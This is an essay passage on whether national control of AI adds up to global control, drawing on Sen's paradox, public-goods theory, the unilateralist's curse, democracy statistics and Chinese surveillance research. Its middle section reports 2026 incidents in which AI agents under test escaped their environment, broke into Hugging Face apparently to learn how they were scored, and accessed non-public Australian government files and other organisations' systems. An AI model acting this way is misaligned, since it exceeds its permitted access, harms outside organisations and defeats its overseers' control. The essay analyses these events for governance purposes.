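Sen proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet three conditions at once. The rule must work whatever rankings people have. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the group's ranking must agree, a condition known as the Pareto principle. And at least two people must each have the final say between at least one pair of outcomes. In the example, A's authority puts "nobody" above "A runs it", and B's authority puts "B runs it" above "nobody". Both states prefer "A runs it" to "B runs it", so the group's ranking is circular.

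This is a problem for the summation claim because, in the proof, two parties with the final say on one choice each are enough to produce the conflict, and the claim gives every state the final say on all the AI within its borders.

One answer is that A and B can waive their rights. They could agree that A will run the system and B will not, a result both would prefer. But once B had stopped, A would want to switch the system off, and once A had started, B would want to run a copy. The agreement would therefore need monitoring and enforcement, like any other bargain. A democracy would also find it harder to waive a right than Prude would, since he speaks only for himself. A's government would have to run a system that its own voters want no country to run, and a new parliament could cancel the agreement.

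Another answer is that Sen misdescribed liberalism. Two early critics, Hillinger and Lapham, argued this. Sen observed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply* that they didn't question the theorem, only whether his condition about personal authority captured the correct notion of liberalism. *Lewd and Prude* (2009) is a blog post about a later criticism by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Its author thinks the argument is really bad, because an outcome that both men prefer looks illiberal only if liberalism aims to produce model individuals of the kind John Stuart Mill admired. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "illiberal", but it doesn't help the summation claim, since B still runs the system when the two states decide separately.

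A more promising answer is to ignore preferences about other people's business. If Prude's opinion about what Lewd reads doesn't count, the conflict disappears. This works well for books but badly for an AI system whose failures could reach A's hospitals and banks, because A then has a good reason to care who runs it. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that a version of Sen's paradox also arises if freedom means the absence of domination, so that nobody has the power to interfere with you at will. It also argues that restricting which preferences people may have is not an easy way out.

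One could resolve the conflict by saying that B should never have had the final say, because running a system that endangers A isn't a purely domestic matter. But a defender of the summation claim can't accept this, since under that claim, B has control of its own AI precisely because the AI is in B.

### When a sum is the wrong calculation

The world's control over AI may not be the sum of national controls. A public good is something that benefits everyone, including those who don't contribute to it. According to Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of such a good is the sum of what each person contributes, but there are two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, while under a best-shot rule, the largest does.

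Suppose ten governments each hold a copy of the same dangerous model, and an inspector rates each government's security from 0 to 10. Nine score 9 and one scores 1. The total is 82 out of 100, but a thief needs only one copy and will go to the state that scored 1. If the other nine improved to 10, the total would rise to 91 and the model would be no safer.

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) similarly classifies global public goods as weakest links, single best efforts, or aggregate efforts, which depend on what all states do together. As Anomaly explains in a review, eradicating polio is a weakest-link good because the disease must disappear from every country. A missile system that could deflect an asteroid is a single best effort because one country could build it for everyone. Slowing climate change is an aggregate effort, and it can succeed without a country as small as Monaco.

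The SARS epidemic shows how much damage a weak link can do. According to Barrett's chapter for the task force, the Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret, which prevented other countries from defending themselves. The disease spread around the world within weeks. International rules at the time required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. Other governments would have received the warning too late even if they had controlled their own health systems perfectly.

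With a weakest-link good, the state making the least effort can't shelter behind the others, because any further cut reduces its own protection by the same amount. A best-shot good tempts everyone to wait for someone else. Theory predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this by having people choose their contributions in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

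The experiment measures willingness to contribute, but a state may be willing and still unable. A poor government may want to protect its copy of a model but have nobody trained to do it. Richer states then have a selfish reason to help, and Anomaly reads Barrett as giving every nation a reason to support the stability of all the others. To accept that help, the poor government must let foreigners into its most sensitive computer systems. Help also fails if the government doesn't mind a leak or would profit from one.

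A single country can supply a best-shot good for everyone. If one country finds a way to stop models from helping criminals write malicious software and publishes it, every other country can use it. According to Barrett, such a good is supplied if the benefit to the country that gains most exceeds the whole cost. The United States met this condition for the polio vaccine, which then became available to the world, but no country met it for many tropical diseases. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10 percent of global research funds went to the 90 percent of the disease burden that affects the world's poorest people.

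Separate national decisions can serve the world well if the good it needs is one that a rich country wants for itself. Even then, people elsewhere benefit from a choice they had no part in, and their own needs may be met later. For example, a method for detecting AI fraud will probably arrive sooner for English than for Hausa.

Once one state allows a developer to publish a dangerous model, people everywhere can copy it. The world is therefore only as cautious about such releases as the least cautious state capable of producing these models.

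### The most optimistic state decides

Like the selfish states in the ten-state example, well-meaning states can produce a bad result. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a case in which any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Each considers the matter separately and tries to do what is best for the world. Nineteen decide against it, but one overestimates the benefits and goes ahead, and the planet cools by almost a degree.

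They call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated what the item is worth. In their model, a project has a true value, and each decider estimates that value with some random error. Everyone goes ahead if their own estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, each decider has some probability *p* of wrongly thinking it positive. The probability that a given decider gets it right is 1 − *p*, and the probability that all *n* get it right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, provided that their errors are independent. The probability that at least one goes ahead by mistake is therefore:

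1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose each state has a 5 percent chance of misjudging a harmful release as beneficial. The chance of a mistaken release is then 5 percent with one state deciding, about 10 percent with two, 40 percent with ten, and 64 percent with twenty. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) includes a proof that this probability approaches certainty as the number of deciders grows, unless there is a limit on how badly any of them can err.

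No decider in this model is biased, since each is as likely to estimate too low as too high. Adding deciders tends to improve the group's decision if the group acts on their average estimate, because the errors cancel out, but it makes the decision worse if the group acts on their highest estimate.

Bostrom and colleagues also give historical examples, including the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this in 1859, but only Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought it was a good idea. He imported a dozen or two from England, and rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

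National control reduces the unilateralist's curse but does not remove it. If a hundred companies could each release a dangerous model and each had an independent 5 percent chance of misjudging it, a mistaken release would be almost certain. If the companies were spread across ten states, and each government made a single decision for all of its companies with the same 5 percent chance of error, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to 40 percent. That is still well above the 5 percent chance if one decision covered the whole world. Bostrom and colleagues note that where there is no relevant international law, deferring to national laws "would merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations", because the nation with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

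#### Shared judgements

The formula assumes that governments make errors independently, but they usually don't. Officials read the same research and listen to many of the same experts. If all ten states always reached the same judgement, the chance of a mistaken release would be 5 percent, as it is for one state. If they shared a single judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be about 23 percent. The real risk at this error rate is therefore probably lower than the 40 percent that complete independence would give.

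This reply succeeds only if the evidence is strong enough to bring governments to the same view. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives a reason to doubt that evidence about extreme risks would be that strong. Disasters are so rare that people have little data and rely on theoretical models, and different models lead them to very different conclusions. Even if governments agree, they could all share the same mistake, which agreement wouldn't correct, though it does make it less likely that one state will act on a mistake only it has made.

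Independent judgement is an advantage if states vote. If the ten states each had a 5 percent chance of error and acted only with majority support, the chance of a mistaken release would be about three in a million. If they all shared one judgement, it would be 5 percent. The 2013 paper adds that some correlation doesn't make majority voting any worse, so the states' judgements needn't be fully independent.

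#### Caution, negotiation and votes

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. States could do this without talking to each other. Each state would ask how good the project probably is, assuming that no other state wants to go ahead. In one version of the model with two deciders, each should act only if its own estimate is at least about half a standard deviation above zero. With four deciders, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. This requires each state to know roughly how many others could act, and to trust them to be equally careful. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can reason this way reliably, which is one reason they also recommend sharing information and voting.

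Armstrong thinks institutions often guard against the unilateralist's curse already. He finds it hard to imagine one city cooling the planet over everyone else's objections, because countries usually settle such matters through long, tedious negotiations in which they learn what the others think. He adds that society depends on people who try things most others consider hopeless. For example, a researcher with a promising malaria drug should pass it on for testing despite a hint of side effects, because later stages exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he wrote in 2016 that future AI would be all three. His argument relies on later checks like those in drug testing, but a government that publishes a model's full files cannot withdraw them afterwards.

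History is another reason for doubt. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, emphasizes a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that mavericks and dissidents have often brought about progress that most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a little recklessness did them good. Neither point settles the historical question, but a long record of useful defiance is weaker evidence about irreversible acts.

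The curse also works in reverse when a project requires everyone's consent, because a single pessimist can block it. Suppose an agreement to delay dangerous releases would benefit all ten states and needs all ten signatures. If each state has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the agreement has a 40 percent chance of failing. Requiring unanimity can therefore go wrong as easily as letting each state decide separately, which is a reason to let a majority decide.

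A majority vote on a project needs an electorate, and the simplest choice is the states that could carry it out. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some states may lack the ability because they judged the project a bad idea and never developed it, so a vote among capable states favours those that liked the idea from the start. They also describe a case in which two of the three parties able to carry out a project support it, but almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. The 2013 paper adds that helping powerful groups coordinate can make things worse for everyone else, as helping members of a criminal cartel would. In the ten-state world with two leaders, the capable states would vote 2 to 0 for the projects, while all ten states would vote 8 to 2 against them.

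## AI incidents that crossed borders in 2026

In June 2026 an American AI system got into an Australian government website without permission, and its developer took almost three months to tell Australia. The harm was small, but later disclosures show in unusual detail who knew what and when, which makes the case a good test of how far one country's control over AI protects people in another.

Tracing a cross-border effect starts with identifying the developer's country and the country where the harm occurred. If these differ, one state had the most direct authority over the AI while people in another were harmed, as in the ten-state example. The next step is to ask what each government could have done beforehand. It also matters when each government found out, since it can't repair a flaw or warn its citizens about a danger it doesn't know about.

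### The Medicare breach

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, opened non-public files on an Australian government website. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The site let researchers look up aggregate statistics on medical services. It belonged to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

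OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reports that the model was unreleased and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The timeline draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare site.

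The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence the agent had seen patient records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" when the government announced the breach. His description of the damage seems fair, but the first account of the agents' activity was incomplete. Marles said then that contact with three other sites, including the institute's, appeared entirely normal. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites, some of it non-public, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

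The Australian prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI itself hadn't noticed it for up to 54 of those days. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI had begun that review after its agents attacked the American technology company Hugging Face in July. Australia remained unaware of the breach for another 29 days, which OpenAI said it had spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

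Early on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, a government agency, keeps for the public to report security flaws. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. They rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the flaw only on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email.

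OpenAI could have told Marles about the breach directly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met him about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on a news aggregator. By then, OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for about three weeks, though Altman may not have known.

The public did not learn of the breach until 24 September. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement that neither side would publish anything about it without the other's consent. The timing of disclosure to Australians therefore depended on an agreement between a foreign company and their own officials. There can be good reasons for a short silence, such as the need to check for further damage.

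### Which government could have prevented it

Australia could have replaced the dated website. After the breach, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected platform. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. Defenders of the summation claim can argue from this that a state that protects its own computers has less need to control anyone else's AI.

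OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. To prevent all of these incidents themselves, the organisations would each have had to find and repair their own weaknesses, whereas OpenAI could watch all of its agents from one place. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't.

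The US government had the most direct authority over OpenAI and could have required such monitoring before June. It had less reason to do so than Australia, because some of the harm from weak monitoring fell on people who don't vote in American elections. Australia, however, could not inspect the tests.

Monitoring has so far done more to speed up warnings than to prevent breaches. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Services Australia had waited 83 days for its warning email, and the Medicare site stayed online for 88 days after OpenAI's agent got in. During such a delay, someone else may find the same flaw. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting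 it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours.

### What Australia did about it

Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and in September the government asked a task force to consider whether the breach involved a criminal offence. The federal police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to HeadTopics, the agent broke no current law. Prime Minister Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether this was why OpenAI had avoided charges. Without an investigation, it remains unclear whether existing law covers a case like this.

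The government also began a rapid review of its own arrangements. The *Terms of Reference*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published on 24 September, cover what AI companies must report, how agencies share information and whether current offences and penalties are enough. They also mention work with other countries on common standards for reporting safety incidents.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld the full report. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. Officials will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would commit it if an AI model it was responsible for developing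 engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

None of these measures was in force when the Australian government announced them. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review recommends that officials consider reporting requirements, but creates no duty to report and sets no start date. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

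Parliament held its own inquiry through a committee with members from both main parties. The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October with early advice. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to be allowed to train models in Australia only if they gave the country's security agencies an early look at those models.

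That condition gives Australia influence only over companies that want to train models there. The final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, suggests that companies training models offshore could meet the same requirements through the network of AI Safety Institutes, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Several governments have set up these institutes to test advanced models. The report's 46 recommendations don't change the law themselves, and this one would depend on institutes that answer to other governments.

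Another recommendation addresses companies' fear of incriminating themselves by barring regulators from basing penalties on information that a company had been obliged to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise companies for what they found. This should make companies more willing to report, but a regulator in Canberra may struggle to gather independent evidence about tests in the United States.

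Australia would also have more power over foreign developers that do business there. OpenAI has a team and customers in Australia, so it has something to lose if it ignores a regulator. Australia would have little power over a developer that did no business there, even though that developer's agent could reach the same websites.

### Other incidents in 2026

AI agents from American companies broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026, but not every incident crossed a border. In the best documented case, in July, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which tests AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently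 to learn how the evaluation scored them.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Services Australia, by contrast, learned of its breach from OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes Hugging Face as an American firm, so the attack was domestic, judged by where the two companies are based. But Hugging Face's platform has users in many countries, and an attack that damaged their work would have had effects abroad.

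Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The first breach was in April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems.

The evidence for a similar incident at Google is thinner. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, reports that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies in May during a cybersecurity test. The article describes this as the first known case of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's breaches in April.

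| Incident | What happened | Did it cross a border? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics site, June | An OpenAI agent opened non-public files | Yes, from the United States to Australia |
| New South Wales government, around the end of September | OpenAI reported another hack within 48 hours | Yes, from the United States to Australia |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI agents broke into the company's systems | No, going by where the companies are based |
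| Anthropic's evaluations, from April | Models breached three organisations | Unclear |
| Google's cybersecurity test, May | Gemini reportedly entered three companies' systems | Unclear |
| Six further OpenAI cases, disclosed in September | Models behaved in ways OpenAI did not intend | Unclear |

To settle the unclear cases, one would need to know where the affected organisations, their computers and their customers are. A company may have its head office in California, servers in Ireland and customers in Brazil. A breach could then count as domestic based on the company's head office but foreign based on its servers or customers.

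Cross-border effects can also be useful. In October, several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs after international security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. The repairs were disruptive, but the discovery gave Australia a chance to fix the flaws before criminals used them.

### How much the incidents prove

One well-documented case is enough to show that a country can suffer harm from an AI system it doesn't govern, but not how often this happens. *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, in the Czech technology magazine Computertrends, notes that companies currently decide whether to disclose such incidents. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues found that most measures developers take to manage risk are voluntary. The known cases therefore come from companies that searched their records and chose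 to publish what they found.

Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. This is some evidence that its models hadn't caused one, but we can't infer anything from it about developers that never looked.

If one test run in ten million led to a breach, a developer could reasonably call breaches extremely rare, yet a billion runs would produce about a hundred. OpenAI's figures are too rough to give a real rate, because several runs may have affected the same organisation and the company was still reviewing its records in October, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

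The incidents are also poor evidence about the worst things AI might do. They were accidents during tests, and the Australian breach exposed little of value. Kwon warned that others might use agents to do similar things on purpose. A deliberate attacker would have no reason to email the victim. If the attacker used a model that anyone can download, the original developer would normally have no record of the activity.

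A defender of national control could still regard the Medicare case as a success. OpenAI found and reported the breach, apologised, and changed its procedures. Australian officials closed the site on the day they confirmed the flaw. Parliament questioned the company in public and the government promised new laws, all without a treaty or a world authority. The 48-hour warning to New South Wales suggests that public pressure worked even before any law changed.

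This is a reasonable point about how institutions learn, but the success depended heavily on luck and OpenAI's goodwill. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. OpenAI was reviewing its records because of the attack on Hugging Face, which happened a few weeks after the breach. Australia's criminal law played no part in the discovery, and OpenAI faced no penalty. A mandatory reporting law, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome, would make the next disclosure less dependent on goodwill, but a company could still report only what it had noticed.

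Even if both governments had fully controlled their own countries' AI, Australians would not necessarily have been protected from the breach. The breach therefore tests the summation claim, although the defender could also object that the claim supposes every state controls its own AI and that neither government was exercising much control over this agent. The agent belonged to an American company and only its effects were in Australia. American officials with perfect control could still have chosen not to protect Australians, and even perfect Australian control over AI developed, sold or used in Australia would not have covered OpenAI's internal test. This is why the Australian committee proposed to put independent experts inside leading AI companies and to work through other countries' institutes, which would give Australians some influence over how companies abroad run their tests.

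## People whose governments do not answer to them

After the Medicare breach, Australians could put pressure on their own government through the press, parliament and the next election. People in many countries have no such means.

The summation claim nevertheless treats every government's decisions as its people's decisions. The objection is a short argument:

1. A government's decisions about AI count as its people's decisions only if they can question the government and replace it.
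2. Billions of people can't question or replace their government.
3. So even if every government fully controlled the AI in its country, billions of people would have no control over AI.

The first premise assumes that to speak for someone, you must be answerable to them. A lawyer's signature can bind a client because the client chose the lawyer, can ask what the lawyer is doing, and can hire a different one. If a stranger declared himself your lawyer and you couldn't dismiss him, he wouldn't speak for you, even if he negotiated a good deal.

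A ruler who doesn't answer to his people may still do what they want. Suppose he bans a dangerous AI model and nine in ten of them are glad. They didn't control the policy, because he would have imposed it even if they had hated it. A ruler who followed public opinion is a harder case, because a change in what people wanted would change the outcome. But they would have this influence only as long as he chose to listen, which is still a form of domination.

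The premise doesn't require elections. A monarch would be partly accountable if newspapers could criticise him and a representative council could remove him. Even a dictator can keep AI under human control, so the objection is about whether people have an equal say over it.

### Who can sign for a country

A government doesn't have to be accountable to bind its country under international law. In 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's minister of war, seized power. After he fell in 1919, the next government cancelled his contracts. Britain, which had never recognised Tinoco's government, complained on behalf of a bank and an oil company. The arbitrator, the American chief justice William Howard Taft, decided in 1923 that Tinoco's acts could bind Costa Rica because he had actually controlled the country. Costa Rica still won on narrower grounds, partly because the bank knew that Tinoco wanted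 its money for himself.

The same rule would apply to AI. In the hypothetical world of countries A, B and C, suppose a general rules B and agrees to let A's developer test an unfinished medical model in B's hospitals. B has legally consented, though most of its billion people have never heard of the agreement and none of them could have stopped it. Similarly, every state could consent to an AI treaty that most of humanity had not agreed to.

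The philosopher Thomas Pogge, in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), describes how much rulers gain from a rule like this. One part of it, which he calls the international resource privilege, lets whoever holds power in a country sell its natural resources in its name. Pogge compares a coup with a robbery. Someone who buys goods from thieves who overpowered a warehouse's guards doesn't become the legal owner, but when generals overthrow a government and sell the country's oil, the rest of the world treats the buyer as the owner. The money helps the generals stay in power, and the prospect of it encourages others to attempt coups.

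A ruler has a similar privilege over AI. He can license a foreign company to train models on the country's medical records, promise it land and electricity for a data centre, or buy a surveillance system with public money. Companies and governments abroad will normally treat these deals as valid, and some of the deals will make him harder to remove. In one respect the damage lasts longer than with oil, because a later government can stop selling oil but can't get back medical records that a company has already copied.

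The parallel is also weaker because a ruler with oil already has the resource and can choose among many buyers, whereas frontier AI comes mostly from a few companies in the United States and China, which could refuse to supply him or insist on conditions. This gives outsiders more influence, but only if the suppliers agree, since a ruler whom American companies turn away may find a Chinese company willing to sell. Refusal can also hurt the people it is meant to help, because a clinic in a dictatorship may need a diagnostic model as much as a clinic anywhere else.

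### How many people live under unaccountable governments

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 74 percent of the world's people, about 6 billion, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50 percent in 2005. It counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, so the split is much closer by country than by population.

Their data come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts help it measure over 600 attributes of political systems. The Electoral Democracy Index combines the attributes that matter most for elections, such as whether the vote is fair, whether everyone can vote, and whether parties, journalists and associations can operate freely. The Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, combines that index with another covering civil liberties, the rule of law and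 the power of courts and the legislature to check the government.

The 74 percent comes from a related measure, Regimes of the World, which uses the same data to sort countries into four types.

| Type | Main features | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 28% | China, Saudi Arabia |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little fairness or freedom | 46% | India, Russia |
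| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections | 19% | United States, Brazil |
| Liberal democracy | The same, with strong civil liberties and checks on the executive | 7% | Germany, Japan |

Some countries are close to the line between democracy and autocracy, and Nord and colleagues say the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. Indonesia and Mexico, which they place just on the autocratic side, together have about 5 percent of the world's people. If both were counted as democracies, the share of people living in autocracies would fall to about 69 percent.

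India's classification makes far more difference. India has 1.44 billion people, nearly 18 percent of humanity, and V-Dem's data place it firmly among the electoral autocracies. If it counted as a democracy, the share of people in autocracies would fall to about 56 percent. According to Our World in Data, which republishes and explains such statistics, the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's reclassification accounts for 1.4 billion of that drop.

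Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, uses a different method. Its staff score each country from 0 to 4 on 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties, then rate it Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Its report *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) found that 21 percent of people live in Free countries, 39 percent in Partly Free ones and 40 percent in Not Free ones. The share in Free countries was 46 percent in 2005, according to *It’s a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (2026), a HeraldNet opinion article on Freedom House's results.

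V-Dem and Freedom House give similar figures for the share of people living in clearly democratic countries, at 26 percent and 21 percent. Their figures for people without democratic government differ more. V-Dem counts 74 percent of people as living in autocracies, while Freedom House counts 40 percent as living in Not Free countries. India accounts for about half of that gap, because V-Dem classifies it as an autocracy and Freedom House rates it Partly Free, with 62 points out of 100.

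The lower figure, 40 percent, is the safer estimate of how many people cannot replace their government. Indian voters cost the ruling party its majority in 2024, and it stayed in office only with the help of coalition partners. Indian democracy therefore provides some accountability, whatever its other faults. The objection to the summation claim does not depend on the higher figure, since 40 percent of humanity is more than 3 billion people. Stateless people may have no government to question.

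Both measures depend on human judgement, and judges can change their standards. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little global decline in more objective signs, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and they suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic. This is a good reason to be cautious about the speed of the decline since 2005, but it casts little doubt on the classification of countries like China and Saudi Arabia.

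China has more AI computing power than any country except the United States, but Freedom House scores it 9 out of 100 for freedom, compared with 81 for the United States. Elected governments also answer to their people only imperfectly, since voters choose between a few parties on dozens of issues at once and may never get a clear vote on AI. Checks between elections can also weaken. Nord and colleagues reclassified the United States from a liberal to an electoral democracy in 2025 after its score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third, though they found its elections largely unaffected.

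### Facial recognition and protest in China

A government may also use AI to become less accountable. The best measurements predate chatbots. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China between 2013 and 2020 to find out whether it helped local authorities suppress protest and whether their purchases helped the companies that made it.

The study combined three kinds of records. News reports documented 9,267 episodes of unrest, including protests, demands and threats such as boycotts. A database of almost 3 million government contracts showed what each authority had bought, and 28,023 of these contracts were between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one of them, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. Software registrations showed what the companies developed afterwards.

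Local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest. This alone doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have more of both. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, since some weather makes people more likely to gather in the streets but is unlikely to affect police software purchases in any other way. When they looked only at the unrest that local weather predicted, they found a similar increase in purchases.

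They used the weather again to test whether the technology worked. Weather that normally encouraged unrest did so less in places where the security agencies had already acquired more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from the use of AI in policing. Agencies that bought more of the technology later hired fewer police officers, and more of their new staff worked at desks.

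The companies benefited as well. Two years after winning its first contract from an agency in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues call this an "AI-tocracy", in which government spending on repression funds innovation and the resulting technology makes repression easier.

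The study has limits. It relies on news reports, which are an imperfect record of protest in a country that censors its press, though the researchers point out that the authorities have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. The researchers also inferred political motives from the timing of contracts, and they don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

The same researchers later found, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. This is the problem of cross-border effects again, since one government's purchases can help another government resist its own people.

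Surveillance hasn't ended dissent in China. Freedom House recorded nearly 1,400 protests and other acts of dissent there in the third quarter of 2025, 45 percent more than a year earlier. These figures are compatible with the findings of Beraja and colleagues, because there might have been more protests without facial recognition. But they count against the idea that the technology has made the government invulnerable.

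### Arguments about more capable AI

For AI that can do most human work, there are arguments but no comparable measurements yet. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve their people partly because they need them. People influence a state visibly by voting, and less visibly by paying its taxes, staffing its offices and serving in its army. Even a dictator needs police officers willing to follow orders, and has to avoid driving too many people into revolt.

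AI could gradually remove a government's dependence on its citizens. If AI systems did most of the work in an economy, the government could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits and would have less reason to keep citizens healthy, educated or content. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce its need for soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Laws that AI systems drafted and interpreted might become too complicated for people to challenge. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the state did.

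This could happen without any government intending it. A state might automate its army or civil service because it feared its rivals would do so first, just as each state in the ten-state example went ahead with its project. Citizens who wanted to stop the automation would have to do so while their influence was already shrinking.

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states in support of their argument. These states get their revenue from oil or similar sources and often pay little attention to their citizens. Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods, including years before they had oil, and found no general tendency for it to do so. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did have this effect after the 1970s, when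 governments began to take the profits that had gone to foreign companies.

Norway suggests why the results might differ. It has plenty of oil money and is one of the three most democratic countries in V-Dem's data, but it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil. A parliament that controls the budget keeps that power when the money comes from a new source. If AI profits work like oil money, the danger is probably greatest where people already have little control over their government.

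The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace people in most of these roles. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption these scenarios share. If progress stopped while states still needed human workers and soldiers, citizens would keep much of their influence. Direct evidence exists for only one small part of the mechanism. Chinese security agencies hired fewer police after buying AI.

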